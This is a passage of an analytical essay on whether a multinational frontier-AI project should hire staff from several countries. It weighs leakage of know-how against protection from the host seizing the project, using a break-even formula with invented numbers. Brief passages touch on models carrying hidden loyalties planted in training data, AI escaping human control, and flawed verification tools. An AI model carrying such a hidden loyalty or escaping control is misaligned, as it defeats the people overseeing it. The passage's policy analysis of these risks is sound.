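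A ban on a state's data centres is nevertheless easier to enforce than a secrecy rule on a returning engineer. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and need chips from a few suppliers. Hausenloy and colleagues propose stopping chip exports to signatories that break the rules. Even the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, as Belfield notes, so its partners would have some power to enforce the ban against it. He also points out that some of these partners depend on American military protection, which might discourage them from using that power.

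Under a ban on national programmes, a host that built a secret copy of the project elsewhere would be breaking the treaty, and monitoring might reveal the copy. But if the host seized the project itself, the other members would already have given up the national programmes that could have competed with it, so the ban would make a successful seizure more harmful even though it reduced the harm from leakage.

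Belfield's alternative is for chip makers to sell their newest chips to the joint project first, and perhaps exclusively. After training a model on them, the project could pass them on to licensed organisations in member states. National programmes would always be behind on hardware, but the partners would have some chips of their own if the project collapsed. This would work only if the chip makers cooperated, and they would probably want compensation for turning away other customers.

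The project could also require members to meet strict security standards before they receive anything from it. This would make it harder for outsiders to steal know-how from a member, though it would not stop the member from using leaked know-how itself. As Khan's theft showed, one member's carelessness can harm all of them. Belfield notes that allies have satisfied the United States about their security in existing intelligence partnerships. Secure laboratories in member states would also help protect against seizure, since the partners could store their parts of the key there. The burden would fall mainly on poorer members and on universities, which might have to leave the work to government laboratories.

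### Joint work that reveals little

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which safety research even rivals such as the United States and China could do together. It considers whether joint work might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. It rates joint work on verification methods and shared protocols as less risky than joint work on infrastructure or on testing models for dangerous abilities, though it does not rule out either of those.

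Verification confirms a claim someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, and need not reveal how the run worked. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents, consist mostly of what the participants already know. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

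Foreign staff who worked only on verification could still make the simpler checks against seizure, such as counting chips and comparing a model's fingerprint. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss methods for checking whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. If these worked, an auditor could tell whether someone had secretly used different data. The auditor would still have to read the declared data to find a hidden loyalty in it, and would learn part of the recipe by doing so.

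Verification work has risks of its own. An inspector could learn about a data centre's hardware and weaknesses, and a government could build a secret flaw into the verification tools so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the tools and paying people who find flaws in them.

Confining mixed staffing to these fields would keep most of the know-how from the partner countries. But the host's engineers would then build the AI while the partners' staff only inspected it, so the partners could not continue the project alone if the host withdrew. Allies may be able to share more, since the four risks were a test for rivals.

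### The restrictions compared

These ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that the host runs the project's security unless the row says otherwise.

| Restriction | Effect on leakage to member states | Effect on the check against seizure | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartments by task | Moderate reduction, unless a state combines what its staff know | Large loss, especially against hidden loyalties | High |
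| Compartments by nationality | Large reduction for each state | Moderate loss, if every compartment has foreign staff | High, with less choice in hiring |
| Vetting by home states | Small reduction | Little change | Low |
| Vetting by the host | Moderate reduction in spying, none in lawful returns | Moderate loss, because the host chooses its watchers | Moderate |
| Closed sites and travel limits | Large reduction in copied files, small in remembered know-how | Large loss without a protected way to warn home | High at SL4 or SL5 |
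| Use of models without weights | Large reduction in stolen weights | Moderate loss, unless auditors have separate access | Low for users, higher for outside researchers |
| Review of results | Moderate reduction in written know-how | Small loss if warnings are exempt, large if not | Moderate |
| Secrecy agreements | Small reduction if the home state wants the knowledge | Moderate loss without protection for honest warnings | Low |
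| Ban on similar work afterwards | Moderate reduction if the home state enforces it, otherwise small | Small loss, because resigning costs more | Moderate, mainly through recruitment |
| Tiers by contribution | Moderate reduction for small members, little for large ones | Moderate loss without equal inspection rights | Moderate, through delays |
| Ban on frontier training outside | Little change in what leaks, but large reduction in its use | Secret copies are easier to detect, but members lose their fallback | High for outside developers |
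| Security standards for members | Little change, but less passes on to outsiders | Small gain | Moderate for members |
| Joint work on verification only | Large reduction | Keeps simple checks, loses most others | High, because the project loses foreign talent |

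## Weighing protection against spread

A foreign engineer who could help prevent a seizure could also help a national programme. Whether a joint project should hire her depends on how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. Mixed staffing is worth its leakage if

s × r × H > q × (P − B)

On the left, s is the chance of a seizure if the host country supplied all the staff, r is the share of that risk that mixed staffing removes, and H is the harm of a seizure. On the right, q is how much mixed staffing raises the chance that a member state gains frontier capability, P is the harm of that spread, and B is its benefit as a counterweight to anyone who tries to dominate the others.

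Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are invented. Suppose s is 5 per cent, r is 40 per cent and q is 20 per cent. Mixed staffing then lowers the chance of a seizure by 2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.4) and raises the chance of a new frontier programme by 20 points. The second change is ten times as large, so the expected harm and benefit of mixing are equal when the net harm of spread, P − B, is a tenth of H. If the net harm is smaller, the project should mix its staff.

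Even among close allies, q could be about 20 per cent when each partner has only a small chance of reaching the frontier through its staff. If each of eight partners independently had a 2.5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would reach it would be about 18 per cent.

### Which terms matter most

The table shows the break-even point when one term changes and the others stay as they were.

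| Change to the example | Net harm of spread at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% of H |
| s = 1% | 2% of H |
| s = 20% | 40% of H |
| r = 10% | 2.5% of H |
| r = 60% | 15% of H |
| q = 5% | 40% of H |
| q = 40% | 5% of H |
| q = 100% | 2% of H |

Doubling s or r has the same effect as halving q, so the terms that matter most are the ones we know least about. For s, the nearest published figure may be from Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, which puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 3.5 per cent over a ten-year project. But the risk probably grows as AI improves, and the estimate is not about joint projects.

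Better AI may raise both sides of the formula. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, made some kinds of coup more plausible because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. A model like that would raise s, and it would also raise P because a national programme that had one could do more damage.

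The project can partly control r and q through the posts it gives foreign staff and the restrictions it puts on them. In the example, a restriction that halved q to 10 per cent and lowered r to 30 per cent would raise the break-even point from 10 to 15 per cent of H. But if spread did very little harm, the same restriction would be a mistake, because it would reduce protection while preventing almost no harm.

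The largest uncertainty is in P − B, because it is the difference between two numbers that are hard to estimate. If P is 30 per cent of H and B is 20 per cent, the net harm is 10 per cent of H. If B is instead 25 per cent, the net harm falls by half, which strengthens the case for mixed staffing as much as doubling s would. If B is greater than P, spread is a benefit and the project has no reason to prevent it. Much of the disagreement between the published proposals is about whether B could be greater than P.

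### Where the authors disagree

Belfield ranks three ways of organising a Western AI project, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Allied project | National project | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Resistant to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

By "secure" he means able to stop people from stealing the AI and misusing it. Resistance to misuse means preventing the people who run the AI from using it to concentrate power or undermine democracy. He ranks a national project first on security, because a government can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks, but last on resistance to misuse, because it concentrates so much power. He argues that in an allied project several governments would have to share and discuss evidence, so a leader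 would be less able to make a very risky decision alone.

The ranking supports the view that both sides of the formula are positive, but we cannot infer from ranks which side is larger. An allied project might be slightly less secure than a national one and much harder to misuse, or much less secure and only slightly harder to misuse. Belfield is also mainly concerned with theft by adversaries. He wants the allies to have access to the project's models, so he would probably accept a good deal of leakage to them as part of the arrangement.

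MacAskill also tentatively favours a joint project. In the Forethought note, he lists two drawbacks compared with a purely American government project: more bureaucracy, and more actors, which could make information security harder. However, he thinks a joint project might be more secure than regulated private companies because governments would be more involved. He expects most of the gains to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Mixed staffing helps guard against dictatorship, but leakage to national programmes threatens the monopoly.

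Hausenloy and colleagues worry most about AI that nobody can control. On that view, another frontier programme is dangerous even if a friendly democracy runs it, so P is large and B hardly matters. This explains why they want many states to join the ban on outside development but few to join the most advanced research. The ban works better the more states join it, and Hausenloy and colleagues think economic benefits and greater safety would attract states even if they had no access to the research. Their plan would keep q low because few countries would have people working on the research. The rest would have to rely on those few to warn them of a seizure.

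Abecassis and colleagues start from the position of countries without frontier AI. Such a country can buy American or Chinese systems and risk having its data copied or its service cut off, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily. They call these outcomes dependency and weakness. For these countries the problem is too little spread, and the blueprint lists wider spread as one benefit of a multinational project. They argue that a single state can easily keep a technology to itself, but a group of states with different interests would find "blanket withholding harder to sustain". But the group might then also find it harder to withhold a model that was too dangerous to share.

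The Intelsat model that Forethought proposed for AI raises the same issue, since Intelsat gave its members all its technical data. One defence is that some spread would be good because it would leave power less concentrated. A project on this model could also limit its membership, share only some kinds of information, and make members protect whatever they received. Its members would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

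In the example, mixed staffing would be worthwhile even if leakage were certain (q = 100 per cent), as long as the net harm of spread was less than 2 per cent of H. This suggests that the difficulty of preventing spread in a project with many governments is not enough reason to reject it. A critic would also need to show that spread among these particular members would do net harm of more than 2 per cent of H.

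### A laboratory for rivals

The most radical argument for sharing is Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They argue that an AI race between the two countries could lead to war before either had won, because the side falling behind might attack while it still could. Disarmament would not work as it did with nuclear missiles, since giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up its benefits for medicine, science and the economy. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could end the race at any time by sharing its model.

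It is hard for the United States and China to trust each other to share their best AI models, because either could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and making the merged laboratory the best in the world. Each country would adapt the shared base model to its own laws and values. They write that "leaks are a feature", meaning that the laboratory would be intended to pass knowledge between the rivals.

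They also want the two countries to split the computing power used to run models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run far fewer copies than its rival. According to the Epoch AI estimate discussed earlier, the United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent. An equal split would give each about 41 per cent, so the United States would have to give up more than two-fifths of its share.

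The joint laboratory would not fully solve the problem of trust. Researchers would go home with knowledge that could help a secret national programme overtake it. Goldstein and Salib expect both governments to direct their AI investment into the laboratory, which would leave less for a secret programme, but each would still need a way to check that the other had done so. Equality between the two powers would also do little to protect anyone else from them.

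Belfield calls an American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI has so many military uses and the risk of espionage is so high. He sees China's access to the technology mainly as a harm, while Goldstein and Salib see it mainly as a protection against war. If Goldstein and Salib are right that a clear American lead would be very dangerous, P − B could be negative even for a rival. But giving that lead away would be a serious loss if Belfield is right that the United States and its allies could use it to take their time over safety.

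### Does leakage prevent domination?

Leakage could protect member states. If the host seized the project but another member already had AI of similar quality, the host would find it harder to dominate everyone.

The size of this benefit depends on how likely domination is. In the example, mixed staffing leaves a 3 per cent chance of a seizure (60 per cent of the original 5 per cent). Even if a member's own AI would undo all the harm of a seizure, its expected benefit would be only 3 per cent of H. If it would undo half the harm, the expected benefit would be 1.5 per cent of H. Members might also fear domination by a country outside the project, or by a host that never broke a rule. If the chance of domination from all sources were 20 per cent, an AI that halved the harm would have an expected benefit of 10 per cent of H.

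Leakage is also an unreliable way to create a counterweight. The capability would have to arrive before the seizure, and the member would need enough chips to run many copies of its model. Remembered methods are only a modest substitute for computing power, as the earlier calculation showed. A member might also keep its programme secret, especially if it was breaking the treaty, and the programme would not deter a host that did not know about it.

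If the other governments did know about it, they might start to race. In Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several, Davidson and Hadshar argue that a developer with a large lead has less incentive to race and can slow down later without losing its lead. Suppose the joint project is twelve months ahead of everyone else and wants to stop for six months to test a dangerous model. If leakage has brought a member's programme to within four months of the joint project, that programme would be ahead by the time the tests finished. The project could still stop, but it would have to trust the member or persuade it to stop too.

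The race objection is weaker among close allies, who might agree to stop together. Ignorance can also cause races. Belfield blames secrecy for some Cold War panics, including American fears of falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. Foreign staff might prevent a similar panic by telling their governments how far the project had got, which they could do without passing on any training methods.

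One country's AI might deter another country from attacking, but it would not deter a terrorist group that had stolen a model, or an AI that had escaped human control. Every new programme is another place where a model could be stolen or escape control, and having one safe AI does not make the next one safe. The danger is greatest if AI makes attack much easier than defence, for example by helping people to design biological weapons.

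These dangers do not have to be very likely to outweigh the protection. Suppose a new programme had a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and this would be five times as bad as a seizure. P would then be 10 per cent of H from this risk alone, which is the break-even point. Davidson and Hadshar accept that spread and loss of control could matter more than concentrated power, though they doubt it. They say they have not modelled the question, and that they consider disaster from misaligned AI less likely than many other people do.

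If the project deliberately shared older models, members could get some of the benefit of a counterweight with less risk. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making a leading project sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective" compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If the frontier moves as fast as the Institute for Progress study implies, these models would be about eleven months behind. The project could choose what to share, which it cannot do with leakage. It could also test the models first, and every buyer would know what the others had. But the models would still be dangerous if someone stole them, and they might be too old to help members stop a host that had the newest one.

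Unplanned leakage therefore seems a poor reason to staff a project with people from several countries. The case for mixed staffing depends mainly on what foreign staff can prevent while they work on the project.

### Who the members are

Spread to Canada or the Netherlands would probably do less harm than spread to a government that might use AI against its neighbours or its own people, so a more accurate version of the formula would calculate q × (P − B) for each member and add up the results. Partners with plenty of chips and engineers of their own could do the most with leaked knowledge. A project could give a poor member with few chips many posts at little risk, as long as that member did not pass the knowledge on.

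Members' political systems also affect s. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to take part in a joint project, 31 per cent did. MacAskill and Hadshar use this to argue for a coalition of democracies instead of a global project. But survey answers are weak evidence of what leaders would do, and even 31 per cent is a large minority.

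Adding members may make a seizure less likely but also more harmful. If one country built AGI alone, the others could threaten it with war or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. If the countries that make the equipment were all inside the project, outsiders would have much less power to resist it. A host that seized both the AI and the supply chain would then face fewer checks than a national project. The excluded countries would also have more reason to steal the model weights, take risks with safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

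Both harms may be smaller for the partnership of bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose. As long as the United States and China are ahead, a government that seized the partnership would still have stronger rivals, and a member that left with the partnership's methods would not be the first to have such capability. Mixed staffing would then be easier to justify by its economic benefits than by its protection against seizure.

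### Whether members may train AI at home

A ban on outside training would lower q if it worked, because returning engineers could not lawfully use what they knew to build a frontier model. If it cut q from 20 to 5 per cent, mixed staffing would be worthwhile up to a net harm of 40 per cent of H. The ban would also raise H, because members would have given up their fallback. Both changes strengthen the case for foreign staff, so a project that forbids its members to compete with it has a particular duty to let them see its internal work.

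The limit on training runs has to be low enough to restrict how members can use leaked methods. In MacAskill's draft treaty, members need approval for training runs of more than 10^27 operations, and they must accept checks that the model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose, and about fifty times the compute that trained GPT-4. A member could legally use leaked methods below it. MacAskill would let the project change the limit as methods improve, but a member that had built a programme just below it would have a reason to vote against lowering it.

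Without a ban, members can use everything their staff bring home, and q depends mostly on their chips and money. The project might then have to keep foreign staff away from its most valuable methods and accept a lower r. Or it could accept that its members will become capable and agree on common safety rules with them in advance.

### One national project or several companies

The formula compares a joint project with mixed staffing to the same project without mixed staffing. Governments may instead have to choose between a joint project and an American national project, in which other countries would have no staff and no formal right to object to how the United States used the AI. This strengthens the case for the joint project, because it would limit a government that would otherwise own everything. A joint project might also reassure rivals. Belfield argues that they would fear a surprise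 attack less, since it would be hard to secretly persuade several allies to support one.

A national project might not prevent spread either. The countries that the United States excluded could build a rival project with some of the necessary resources, including Dutch chipmaking machines, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Scandinavian energy. Belfield regards this as very much a second-best option for them. But if exclusion made a rival project likely enough, letting the allies in would reduce the number of frontier programmes, and q would be negative.

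The answer could reverse if the alternative is several competing companies. Each could expose the others' misconduct, and none would have all the chips or all the best engineers. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that one central project would probably work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. But companies may cut corners to beat each other, and *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on safety.

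Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a seizure is 2 per cent with several companies and 3 per cent with a joint project that has mixed staffing. Suppose also that the joint project's better security lowers the chance of spread by 10 percentage points. The joint project then adds 1 per cent of H in expected harm from a seizure and avoids 10 per cent of the net harm of spread. The break-even point is again a tenth of H, but the joint project is now better only if the net harm of spread is greater than that. Someone who thinks that spread is fairly harmless should therefore prefer mixed staffing to a host-only joint project, but might prefer several companies to either.

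It is uncertain whether a joint project would be more secure than the companies. Belfield thinks it would be, because governments can impose stricter rules. Davidson and Hadshar think that a single project would be harder to steal from but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. They also think the US government could protect several companies if it chose to. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, a joint project might increase the risk of seizure while doing little to prevent spread, and mixed staffing could only partly make up for that.
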